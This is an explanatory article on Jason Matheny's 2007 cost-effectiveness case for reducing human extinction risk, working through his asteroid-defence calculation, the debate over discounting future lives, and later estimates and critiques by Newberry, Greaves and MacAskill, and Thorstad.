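# Jason Matheny's cost-effectiveness case for reducing human extinction risk (2007)

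## Before 2007: the price of a life-year and early arguments about extinction

In 2007 Jason Matheny, a health economist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in *Risk Analysis*, that preventing human extinction could be worth a good deal of money even if extinction is very unlikely, because prevention saves all future human lives as well as present ones. In his worked example, a $20 billion asteroid defence cost $2.50 for each year of life saved. He later directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and then led the RAND Corporation, according to *Dr. Jason Matheny*, a profile by the think tank CNAS.

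The article combines the economics of saving lives with a moral argument about extinction that grew out of the nuclear debates of the 1980s. These two lines of work had previously had little connection.

### How economists compare ways of saving lives

Health agencies cannot afford to fund every good project. Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks projects by their cost per unit of benefit. One common unit is the life-year, which is one year of life lived by one person. If a $1 million vaccination programme prevents the deaths of 50 children who would each have lived another 60 years, it saves 3,000 life-years at about $333 each. If a $1 million surgery programme gives 100 elderly patients five more years each, it saves 500 life-years at $2,000 each. The agency can rank vaccination above surgery without deciding how many dollars a life-year is worth.

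Cost-benefit analysis requires that decision because it also puts the benefits into money, so that an analyst can ask whether a project is worth doing at all. For deaths prevented, the usual price is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks or demand for accepting them. If 100,000 workers each want an extra $50 a year to accept an additional 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they receive $5 million for one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life in the group, though none of them would accept certain death for it. At this price, the vaccination programme produces $250 million of benefit for $1 million. In *The Big One*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2007) reports that standard estimates for rich countries are a few million dollars.

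An expected death is an example of an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives. An analyst who uses expected value ranks it equal to a project that is certain to save 100. Many people accept this reasoning for ordinary risks, but it is more contentious when the probability is one in a hundred million and the potential loss is human extinction.

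Then there is timing. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than a present one. At a rate *r*, an analyst divides a benefit that arrives *t* years from now by (1 + *r*)^*t*. Because the rate compounds, small differences in it become enormous over long periods:

| Discount rate | Present worth of a life-year 100 years away | Present worth of a life-year 1,000 years away |
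|---|---|---|
| 0% | one year | one year |
| 1% | about 135 days | about 25 minutes |
| 5% | under 3 days | about 20 quadrillionths of a second |

Discounting also limits the value of the whole future. One life-year per year forever is worth 100 present life-years at a 1% discount rate and 20 at 5%. An analyst who discounts life-years at 5% therefore values the entire future of a population of 6 billion at 120 billion life-years, the number that 6 billion people live in 20 years.

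Whether to discount lives in this way depends on the reason for discounting. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden distinguish the two main reasons economists give. One is a reason to discount future consumption: people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The other is pure time preference, which means counting someone's welfare for less merely because it comes later. An economist can consistently set pure time preference at zero and still discount consumption. Matheny argued against discounting future lives, and without some such argument the far future hardly affects the calculation.

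### The last one per cent

The moral argument came from people thinking about nuclear war. In 1983 several scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill the Northern Hemisphere for months, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. A group of 40 biologists who assessed the findings could not rule out human extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), presenting the results in *Foreign Affairs*, disagreed with a view he had encountered among writers on strategy, that the findings raised the stakes only about tenfold because that is roughly the difference between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone.

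Sagan counted the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. He assumed a constant population, an average lifetime of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he gave as typical for the evolution of a successful species. That makes 100,000 further generations of about 5 billion people, or some 500 trillion people. By this count, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed 500 million.

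The figure of ten million years is the least certain of these inputs, but even if humanity lasted only another 10,000 years, the same arithmetic would make extinction about a thousand times worse than the smaller war. The argument depends on the premise that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a life cut short. Sagan did not defend that premise at length. He offered the count for those who insist on putting extinction into numbers, and he also named other losses, among them culture, science and the meaning of our ancestors' efforts.

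The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the argument its best-known form a year later, at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit thought most people would say that the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He held that the difference between the two wars is much larger.

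With 6 billion people alive, the first step kills 5.94 billion and the second kills the remaining 60 million. Parfit's reason for judging the second step worse, as Alexandrie and Eden summarise it, is that it irreversibly prevents all later generations from existing. After the first step, the survivors can still have children, and their descendants may rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for a billion more, so the second step could prevent nearly all of human history.

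Parfit's comparison depends on two assumptions. The surviving 1% must have a fair chance of recovering, since otherwise the war that kills 99% would also lead to extinction, only more slowly. Future lives must also be good on the whole, which some philosophers deny. Neither assumption is far-fetched, but a calculation that uses Parfit's conclusion relies on both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), writing in *Utilitas*, extended the count to people who might one day live around other stars. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. He added that the result changes for someone who cares only about existing people. On that view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of some 6 billion lives, a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty or disease.

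### Pricing asteroids

None of these writers asked what it would cost to lower the risk. Two lawyers, Gerrard and Barber (1997), came closer in *Asteroids and Comets*. They used an astronomer's estimate that an object large enough to kill a billion people hits Earth about four times every million years. That averages 4,000 deaths a year, close to the number of Americans who drowned in 1995. They multiplied this by a rule-of-thumb value of $4–8 million per life and concluded that the risk would justify spending $16–32 billion a year. Astronomers had proposed a network of search telescopes that would have cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and that annual cost was less than a thousandth of the spending the risk would justify.

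The calculation prices billions of deaths at American rates but leaves out future generations. Even so, it implies that governments were spending far too little. Gerrard and Barber wondered whether the neglect came from discounting the lives of remote generations, a practice that some US agencies and at least one court had formally adopted. They also blamed a "giggle factor", since the public knew the threat mainly from films.

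However, they did not recommend building a defence. Deflecting a large asteroid would probably take nuclear explosives, and they judged that keeping such a system ready when no known object was on its way would endanger more people, through accident or crime, than asteroids do. A cost-effectiveness estimate that counts only construction costs omits this danger.

### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, addressed extinction directly in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He valued each life at $50,000 and put the loss from an asteroid impact that kills everyone at $600 trillion. The deaths of the 6 billion people then alive would account for only $300 trillion of this. Parson, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, explains that Posner doubled the number of deaths to account for future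 lives not lived.

The doubling is a very modest allowance for future generations, because it values all of them together the same as the generation now alive. If Posner had used Sagan's 500 trillion future people at the same $50,000 each, the loss would have been about $25 quintillion, roughly 40,000 times higher.

The $50,000 figure is a hundredth of a conventional $5 million value for a life. Posner accepted the usual values for ordinary risks but proposed cutting them a hundredfold wherever the probability of death is below one in a million. He argued that existing studies do not cover such tiny risks, and that people tend to ignore them. Parson found neither point persuasive. At $5 million a life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth $5, so it is hardly surprising that researchers have not observed people trading in smaller risks, and the lack of data is no evidence for a lower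 value. Nor do people always ignore small risks, since they often overestimate those that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. Posner also argued by analogy that, because willingness to pay behaves irregularly when risks are large, it might do so when they are very small. Parson replied that in the standard models the value of a life settles to a constant once the risk falls below roughly one in a thousand.

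Oddly, the cut makes the death of a quarter of humanity more costly than extinction in Posner's figures. For a smaller asteroid, which would kill 1.5 billion people and has a yearly probability of about 1 in 250,000, he went back to $2 million a life and arrived at a loss of $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction. At conventional values of a life, extinction would cost between $24 quadrillion and $60 quadrillion, even if future people were counted as only one more population the size of the one then alive.

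Posner used these totals in what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided current yearly spending on a risk by the loss it would cause, which gives the probability implied by the spending. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. Divided by $600 trillion, that implies a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 150 million, which is not far from the estimated frequency of the largest impacts, so the budget looks roughly right. Divided by $3 quadrillion, it implies a chance of about 1 in 750 million for the smaller impact, which is about 3,000 times too low. Posner concluded that the country should spend more. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) also applied this yearly accounting to tsunamis, matching each year's cost of protection with that year's expected loss.

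Asteroid risk is easier to assess because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike. Posner also examined a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some physicists had discussed a remote possibility that its collisions could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Without that risk, Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million. He then multiplied $600 trillion by a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, added up ten years of operation at a 3% discount rate, and got an expected loss of about $500 million, which meant the collider should not run. But European physicists had put the upper bound on the probability at 1 in 500 million a year, and Parson showed that with this number the expected loss drops to $10 million and the collider is worth having. When nobody knows the probability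 to within a factor of fifty, the method's result depends on the analyst's guess.

Parson had a more basic complaint, which applies even to asteroids. Posner compared total spending with total loss, which does not show what the next dollar would achieve. There may be no way to reduce a catastrophic risk, in which case the right amount to spend on reducing it is nothing, or a cheap measure may eliminate it. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know what a particular measure costs and how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe.

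### The gap in the literature

Matheny looked for roughly this kind of study in EconLit, an index of economics research, and the Social Sciences Citation Index, and reported that "virtually nothing" had appeared on the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risks. The claim is narrower than it may sound, because Matheny cited Posner's book in his opening lines, and two social science databases would not necessarily turn up a law-review article on asteroids. But Posner had put a price on the catastrophe without estimating what a remedy would cost, and Gerrard and Barber had derived a budget without working out how many lives it would save.

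Matheny guessed at the reason in an introduction that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH* reproduces. Extinction may seem impossible or inevitable, and in either case out of our hands. It may seem unimportant next to the social problems that economists usually study. Or the problems of method and philosophy may seem too hard to solve. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that Posner gave a blunter explanation in a talk, calling such hazards "too weird for most people to take seriously". Posner's own trouble in settling on a price for a life suggests that the difficulties of method were also real.

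## Matheny's 2007 calculation and its assumptions

Parson had noted that Posner's calculations lacked two numbers, the cost of a remedy and its effect on the probability of a catastrophe. Matheny supplied both for a large asteroid impact. Asteroids are probably not the most likely cause of human extinction, but the estimate of their frequency is based on more than opinion.

### From 1.6 million years to $2.50

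Matheny began with what an impact would destroy. If no preventable disaster ended humanity this century, he supposed, it would last about as long as *Homo erectus* did, which leaves it another 1.6 million years. He also assumed a steady population of 10 billion:

1.6 million years × 10 billion people = 1.6 × 10^16 life-years

He put the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres or more across will hit Earth this century at one in a million, and he took such an impact to mean extinction. A system to find and deflect these asteroids would cost $20 billion and halve the chance:

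1.6 × 10^16 life-years × 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 8 billion life-years

$20 billion ÷ 8 billion life-years = $2.50 per life-year

The 8 billion life-years are an expected value. In one of every two million cases, the system would save 16 quadrillion life-years. In the rest it would change nothing, because no asteroid comes or the system fails to stop it.

Matheny compared asteroid defence with a benchmark of $100,000 per life-year, which American health programmes commonly exceed. He estimated that asteroid defence would cost 40,000 times less. He also considered a more pessimistic assumption, that humanity will die out in 1,000 years whatever we do. Asteroid defence would then save 5 million expected life-years at $4,000 each, still far below the benchmark. With his other inputs fixed, the cost per life-year is $4 million divided by the number of years humanity has left.

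### How far the inputs can be wrong

The formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. The cost would reach $100,000 only if the inputs were too favourable by a combined factor of 40,000.

The figure of 1.6 million years is the least certain of the assumptions. When the security writer Bruce Schneier linked to Matheny's article on his blog in 2008, one reader objected that the lifespans of other species are a poor guide to a species that controls its own environment and might settle in space. This is fair, but a species that controls its environment can also wreck it, so it is hard to say whether the estimate is too high or too low. Cutting it a thousandfold, to 1,600 years, raises the cost to $2,500.

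The probability has better support. One in a million per century means one impact every 100 million years, and the 10-kilometre object that Gerrard and Barber name as the accepted cause of the dinosaurs' extinction fell 65 million years ago. It is less clear that such an impact would kill every human, since some mammals survived the last one and humans can store food. If only one in ten impacts of this size killed everyone, the cost would be $25.

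The claim that $20 billion would halve the risk is harder to defend. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* adopts the 50% figure but warns that objects large enough to cause extinction may be beyond current deflection technology. The $20 billion cost looks reasonable. AI Impacts cites a 2010 report, *Defending Planet Earth*, which estimated that finding 90% of near-Earth objects above 140 metres and testing a deflection mission would cost $250 million a year for somewhat under a decade. Even if that spending continued for a century, it would total $25 billion, or about $3 per life-year at 50% effectiveness. A working system would also stop smaller impacts, so counting its whole cost against extinction prevention overstates the cost of reducing that risk.

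Waiting to build a deflection system until astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit Earth would provide much the same protection for less money. According to Gerrard and Barber, astronomers would probably discover an asteroid big enough to threaten the whole world decades or centuries before it hit, which would leave time to build the system. The telescope network that astronomers proposed in 1992 would have cost about $300 million over 25 years, including construction. If the telescopes and a deflection system built only on demand could halve the risk, the cost would fall to about four cents per life-year, because there would be only a tiny chance of ever having to pay for the deflection system. Long-period comets are the exception, because astronomers usually spot them only 250 to 500 days before they arrive. In 1996, an amateur discovered a comet just two months before it passed 9.5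 million miles from Earth. But these comets make up a tiny fraction of the objects that might hit Earth.

Waiting also postpones the dangers of the deflection system itself. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that the technology to divert approaching bodies is even more dangerous than the bodies themselves. Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect a harmless one towards it. On Matheny's numbers, the system lowers the chance of extinction by one in two million over a century, so if misuse or accidents raised it by the same amount, the system would have no net benefit. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a standing nuclear system is that safe.

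Some events supported the worry. Gerrard and Barber report that in 1996 China refused to sign a treaty with Russia banning nuclear tests, saying the weapons might be needed against asteroids. Later that year, an American scientist returned from a conference in Russia and said that Russians were considering nuclear-armed missiles that could be ready to launch within 90 minutes of a sighting. When Gerrard and Barber raised the danger with Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, he answered that the confidence created by international cooperation far outweighed the danger of misuse. He may have been right about ordinary wars, but he offered no estimate, and the margin here is very thin, though none of this weakens the case for telescopes.

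### Should a later life-year count for less?

In calculating the $2.50 figure, Matheny gave a life-year a million years from now the same weight as one this year. He considered four arguments for giving the later life-year less weight.

The simplest argument for discounting future lives is time preference. Matheny replied that impatience within one's own life does not justify valuing another person's life less because that person is born later. Compounding also makes the implications of discounting hard to accept. At 5% a year, one life in 2011 is worth about 300 million lives in 2411, not a billion as the technology site Gizmodo states.

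Governments sometimes act as if lives in the distant future have value. Gerrard (2000), in *Risks of Hazardous Waste Sites versus Asteroid and Comet Impacts*, reports that the United States was spending about $6 billion a year to clean up hazardous waste sites, mainly to protect hypothetical future residents. It spent about $3 million on detecting asteroids and comets.

Diminishing marginal utility is a better reason for discounting, since an extra dollar is worth less to richer descendants. Matheny accepted this reason for ordinary goods but denied that it applies to existence, since a person does not benefit less from being alive when others in her century are well off. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, examined both time preference and the argument from growth. He concluded that discount rates are unhelpful and misleading for climate policy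 because of its particular uncertainties and its long horizons, which are still much shorter than those in Matheny's case.

The third argument is that future people may never exist, because something else may kill us first. Matheny replied that the expected number of future life-years should already include the chance of later extinction, so an analyst who also discounts for it counts the same risk twice. He added that the usual discount rates would be far too high for this purpose. The astronomer Martin Rees had given humanity even odds of reaching 2100, which was about as pessimistic as published estimates got. That is a risk of only about 0.75% a year, and Rees was speaking of civilisation, so treating his odds as odds of extinction makes them even more pessimistic. A constant 1% discount rate, read as an annual risk of extinction, would leave humanity about one chance in 23,000 of lasting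 another 1,000 years.

The point about double counting is correct, but Matheny's own example does not quite follow it. He supposed that humanity would last 1.6 million years if it avoided preventable disasters this century, rather than calculating that figure from the chances of extinction in each later period. The $2.50 figure therefore hardly accounts for uncertainty about survival, and later critics emphasized this background risk.

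The last argument is about opportunity cost. If we invested the $20 billion at a real return of 5%, our descendants would have about $2.6 trillion to spend on protection a century from now. Matheny answered that investing sums large enough to matter would push returns down, and that research into countermeasures also compounds because new knowledge builds on old. He also thought the chance to reduce the risk might not last. Extinction will become less likely if people settle other planets, and most of the useful work may fall within the next few centuries.

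These replies work better for some risks than for others. The risk from asteroids is about the same in every century, and the tools for addressing it will probably get cheaper, so waiting does relatively little harm. Engineered diseases could arrive long before an investment produces returns. In both cases the question is when to spend, and placing a lower value on future lives is a clumsy way to answer it.

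The legal scholars Sunstein and Rowell would question the framing of this dispute. They argue that regulators discount the money people would pay to reduce a risk, and that nobody wants to discount health and life as such. For dangers far in the future, regulators can use what people will pay now. This creates a problem for Matheny that his four replies do not address. His $100,000 benchmark reflects what Americans spend on life-years for themselves and their contemporaries, and they might pay much less for a stranger's life-year in the year 50,000, even with a discount rate of zero. Sunstein and Rowell acknowledge that discounting can produce serious unfairness between generations. Matheny could reply that present willingness to pay is a poor measure of what we owe to future people, who cannot tell us what they would pay, but that is a moral claim that the benchmark does not establish.

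### What discounting does to the price

Matheny also gave results for readers who wanted to discount anyway:

| Yearly discount rate on future life-years | Cost per life-year saved | Below the $100,000 benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.50 | yes |
| declining, and zero after 300 years | $140.65 | yes |
| 1% | $40,000 | yes |
| 3% | $120,000 | no |
| 5% | $200,000 | no |

The constant-rate rows follow from the formula for the present value of a payment that goes on forever, which the chapter *Time and Life* gives as *X*/*r*, where *X* is the yearly amount and *r* is the discount rate. Ten billion people live 10 billion life-years a year, so their whole future is worth 10^10/*r* present life-years, or one trillion at 1%. The system saves one two-millionth of that, or 500,000 life-years, so $20 billion works out to $40,000 per life-year. The formula can leave out the 1.6 million years because,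 at 1%, nearly all the value lies in the next few centuries, and it makes almost no difference whether humanity lasts 2,000 years or 2 million.

On this formula, the system meets the benchmark at any discount rate up to 2.5%. Even that limit is generous, because the formula treats the asteroid as if it would hit today. Matheny's one-in-a-million chance covers a century, and a disaster in 2090 should be discounted. If the risk is spread evenly over 100 years and the $20 billion is still due at the start, the cost rises to about $63,000 at a 1% rate and about $380,000 at 3%, and the highest rate that meets the benchmark falls to about 1.4%.

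The declining schedule gives a very low cost per life-year. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed such a schedule in *Gamma Discounting* (2001), after asking more than 2,000 economists what rate they would use for long-term projects. His rate is 4% for the first five years, 3% until year 25, 2% until year 75, 1% until year 300, and zero after that. By year 300 a life-year is worth about 1.8% of a present one, and it keeps that value for the rest of human history. Over 1.6 million years this adds up to the equivalent of nearly 29,000 undiscounted years, of which the first three centuries contribute only 46. With Matheny's other inputs, the cost is about $139 per life-year, within 2% of his figure.

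An analyst can use ordinary discount rates through the end of her grandchildren's lifetimes and still get a result close to Matheny's, as long as the rate eventually reaches zero. If it settled permanently at 1% instead, the far future would count for practically nothing.

### The claim of $16–32 billion a year

Matheny also made an argument that does not depend on valuing future generations. He wrote that even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, traditional values of a statistical life would warrant spending $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quoted this estimate as a more realistic valuation than $750 trillion a year, a figure derived from pricing all future lives at $50,000 each.

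Matheny's range is roughly 50 times higher than his own odds imply. One chance in a million per century is one in 100 million per year. With about 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, that comes to 66 expected deaths a year. At $5–10 million each, preventing all of them would be worth $330–660 million a year. The US transport department's 2011 value of $6.2 million per life, reported by Gizmodo, gives about $410 million.

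He took the range from Gerrard and Barber, who calculated it for smaller, more frequent impacts. Their figure of 4,000 deaths a year assumes impacts that each kill a billion people and happen four times every million years. Such impacts are 400 times as frequent as the one in Matheny's example and kill less than a sixth as many people, which explains the gap. The figure is uncertain even for these smaller impacts. Elsewhere in the same article, Gerrard and Barber put the frequency of kilometre-sized impacts at about one every 500,000 years, which would halve the total at a billion deaths each. They also gave the range as a budget for detection, not for a defence system. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* later gave an estimate of 91 expected deaths a year from asteroids and comets, which at $5–10 million each again comes to less than $1 billion.

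Expected deaths do not capture everything people would lose. Boslough (2019) grants that they are easy to estimate and treat all countries alike, but calls them a flawed and confusing proxy for irreplaceable and cascading losses, which nobody can measure objectively. Someone who gives weight to those losses could defend a larger budget, but would need an argument Matheny did not give.

A more modest version of the claim holds up. A few hundred million dollars a year is about 100 times what the United States was spending on detection, so a government that cared only about living people still had reason to buy telescopes. The $20 billion system would roughly break even over a century, since it would cost $200 million a year and halving the risk is worth $165–330 million a year. But if humanity had only one generation left, the system would be useful for perhaps 30 years and would return at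 most $10 billion, so Matheny's case for the full defence system depends on counting future people.

### Bioterrorism, computers and refuges

Matheny used asteroids only as a worked example. He thought bioterrorism might be the most severe extinction risk of the time, because engineering a virus takes less knowledge than building a nuclear weapon, the materials were becoming easier to get, and a disease multiplies after its release. He did not repeat the calculation for bioterrorism, and he had no record of past events from which to estimate the probability. The result depends heavily on that probability. If the chance of extinction from an engineered disease this century were one in 10,000, a programme that halved it could cost $2 trillion and still save life-years at $2.50 each.

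Matheny mentioned artificial intelligence in only one clause. His list of technologies that did not yet exist included self-improving computers that might outdo human ingenuity in creating powerful weapons. He gave no probability for this and proposed no remedy.

Matheny favoured refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild, as a remedy for extinction risks in general. A refuge does not depend on guessing correctly which disaster will come, and it fits the moral argument he took from Parfit and Sagan unusually well. If a refuge let a few thousand people survive a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone, it would save almost none of those alive at the time but possibly all the generations to come. It would have almost no value if only present lives counted, but an analyst who also counted future lives, as Matheny did, might rank it above asteroid defence,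 provided the survivors could rebuild.

Matheny favoured a portfolio of measures to protect humanity, including programmes against disease and poverty, because a healthy and contented world population is less likely to produce a global war or catastrophic terrorism. This was his answer to the objection that a method giving such large values to small changes in probability would commit us to spending everything on asteroids and nothing on AIDS or hunger. The Lifeboat Foundation quotes him as saying that we already take "extraordinary measures" to save some endangered species, and that it might be reasonable to do as much for our own.

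His answer is plausible, but he did not estimate how much a dollar spent on AIDS lowers the chance of extinction, and without that estimate nobody can say how large a share of the portfolio AIDS should get. A simpler reason not to spend the whole budget on asteroids is that the $2.50 figure is an average over one $20 billion project. Once the telescopes are running and most large asteroids have known orbits, another $20 billion would reduce the risk much less. Economists' standard tools suit marginal changes and risks they can price, according to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026). Matheny applied those tools to extinction by choosing a risk with a known frequency and a project with a known cost, neither of which he had for bioterrorism.

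## From 2008: new estimates and the dispute over counting future lives

Matheny thought bioterrorism might be a worse danger than asteroids, but he never put a price on preventing it. Ten years later, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried. They took his future of 10 billion people for 1.6 million years, rounded the total down to 10^16 life-years, and used this formula:

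cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N is the expected number of catastrophes in a century, L is the number of life-years each catastrophe would destroy, and R is the share of the risk the programme removes. Matheny's asteroid calculation has the same form.

The programme was a century of better health systems in every country. Using World Bank figures, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put its cost at $250 billion. The World Bank thought such an investment would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but they credited it with removing only 1% of the extinction risk. They had no record from which to estimate N, so they tried three methods:

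| Source of the probability | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year, undiscounted | At a 1% discount rate | At a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.125–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Risk assessment of laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
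| Extrapolation from past attacks and wars | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,100 | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Without discounting, every estimate is far below Matheny's $100,000 benchmark. With discounting at either rate, only the survey estimate meets it, and the survey is the weakest evidence of the three. It was an informal poll of people attending a conference on global catastrophes, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the answers subjective and unreliable. The laboratory estimate is also open to question because it includes a "somewhat arbitrary" 1-in-10,000 chance that a pandemic of this kind would end humanity. C, L and R are the same in all three rows, so the 12,500-fold spread in the undiscounted costs comes entirely from the different probability estimates.

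Millett and Snyder-Beattie also misreport the cost of Matheny's asteroid system as $1 billion instead of $20 billion. At $1 billion, his formula would give 12.5 cents per life-year, not the $2.50 they quote. The error does not affect their own results.

### Asteroids after the survey

Meanwhile, the asteroid problem had changed. By 2021 astronomers had tracked over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, and very probably all of those above 10 kilometres. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, estimated what this search had been worth:

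$600 million ÷ (1/1,500,000 × 1% × 1/20 × 10^14 lives) = $18,000 per life

The search had cost about $600 million. Before it began, the chance of a 10-kilometre impact in a given century was about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry estimated a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone, and a 1-in-20 chance that humanity would use a warning to prevent the disaster. The 10^14 lives are those still to come if people never leave Earth. If each life lasts 80 years, $18,000 per life is about $225 per life-year, or 90 times Matheny's figure. The biggest reason for the gap is the 1% estimate, because Matheny had assumed that the impact would certainly kill everyone.

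Newberry repeated the calculation for asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres, which he took to threaten 1.9 billion deaths but not extinction. Such an impact had a 1-in-5,000 chance per century, and the search cost $31,600 per life saved. Counting a million years of Earth-bound descendants therefore made the search look less than twice as cost-effective as counting only the deaths from a smaller impact. Future lives affect the result far more if there are many more of them. With 10^27 lives around the solar system, one dollar saved about 500 million of them.

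The search also reduced the value of further work. Now that astronomers know where the large asteroids are, the estimated chance of a 10-kilometre impact in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. In Matheny's formula, those odds raise the cost from $2.50 to $375 per life-year. If only 1% of such impacts would kill everyone, the cost rises to $37,500, which is still below $100,000 but leaves little room for error in his other inputs.

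Newberry estimated that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion, or just under $1,800 per life. The figure per life is too low on his own assumptions, because he treated 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction when it is the chance of an impact. He therefore left out the 1% chance that an impact would cause extinction, which he had used in his estimate for the earlier search. Including it raises the cost to $180,000 per life. He also assumed that finding the asteroids would remove nearly all of the risk. If a warning helps only one time in 20, the cost rises to $3.6 million per life.

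Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, included both factors. They were defending the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter more than anything else about them, and they compared work on extinction risks with malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. Their results depend on the expected number of future people:

| Lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
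|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid search | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |

The pandemic row uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme and the average of their two lower sets of probabilities, about 1 in 22,000 per century. In the last column, where humanity stays on Earth, malaria nets do slightly better than pandemic prevention and about 800 times better than further asteroid searches. The estimates in the other columns depend on some chance that humanity settles space, though a very small one is enough. A one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system gives 10^18 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill regarded 10^24 as a low estimate but worried that an argument based on it alone would depend on tiny probabilities of speculative futures.

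### Background risk

All these figures assume that humanity will have a very long future if it avoids one disaster. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that these estimates ignore background risk, the extinction risk from all other causes, now and in later centuries. Stopping an asteroid achieves much less if a war or a disease is likely to kill everyone a few centuries later.

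A simple model in his *High risk, low reward* shows how much less. If every later century carries the same extinction risk *r*, the expected number of later centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*. Matheny allowed for 16,000. With his other inputs fixed, the cost per life-year is $40,000 divided by the number of centuries:

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected later centuries | Cost on Matheny's odds | Cost on post-survey odds |
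|---|---|---|---|
| None for 1.6 million years | 16,000 | $2.50 | $375 |
| 1% | 99 | about $400 | about $60,000 |
| 1 in 6 | 5 | $8,000 | $1.2 million |
| 50% | 1 | $40,000 | $6 million |

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and a 50% risk matches Martin Rees's even odds. Matheny's 2007 system would meet his $100,000 benchmark even at a 50% background risk, so background risk alone does not defeat his argument. But a risk that high removes most of his margin for error elsewhere in the calculation. On the post-survey odds, the system meets the benchmark only if the background risk is below about 1.6% a century, and the threshold would be lower if some people might survive the impact.

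Thorstad also recalculated the pandemic figures, assuming that the $250 billion lowers the biological risk only in this century. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the laboratory-based estimate rises from $31–$1,600 to between $60,000 and $3.1 million per life-year. With a total risk of 1%, it is $3,000 to $150,000. For the survey-based estimate he gives $250–$1,000 at 20%, but he copied the lowest survey probability as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. Correcting this raises the top of the range to $10,000.

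He compared these results with the best global health charities, which save a life-year for about $100. That standard is a thousand times stricter than Matheny's. It is the right one for a donor who can give anywhere in the world, but a health ministry in a rich country already pays far more than $100 per life-year and could reasonably use Matheny's.

If warnings that humanity is in great danger are right, the case for removing any single danger is weaker, and the case for reducing every risk at once is no stronger. In Thorstad's model, halving this century's total risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because the larger cut protects a shorter expected future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the related point that people who acknowledge a risk of extinction have less incentive to prevent it, because they have a reason to consume before it happens.

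### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad's table-turning result depends on the risk staying high. Matheny had already suggested that the risk would fall, because colonies on other planets would make extinction less likely. Thorstad calls this idea the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, and agrees that it could restore the huge value of reducing extinction risk, but only if the danger ends soon and almost completely. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of human life at present levels. If the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century.

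Thorstad doubts that it will. He thinks one of the best arguments that it will comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people care less about extra consumption as they get richer and spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. But the model ties risk to consumption, while the dangers that worry most pessimists come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others. Some safety research also creates new dangers. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection, for much the same reason that Sagan and Ostro gave.

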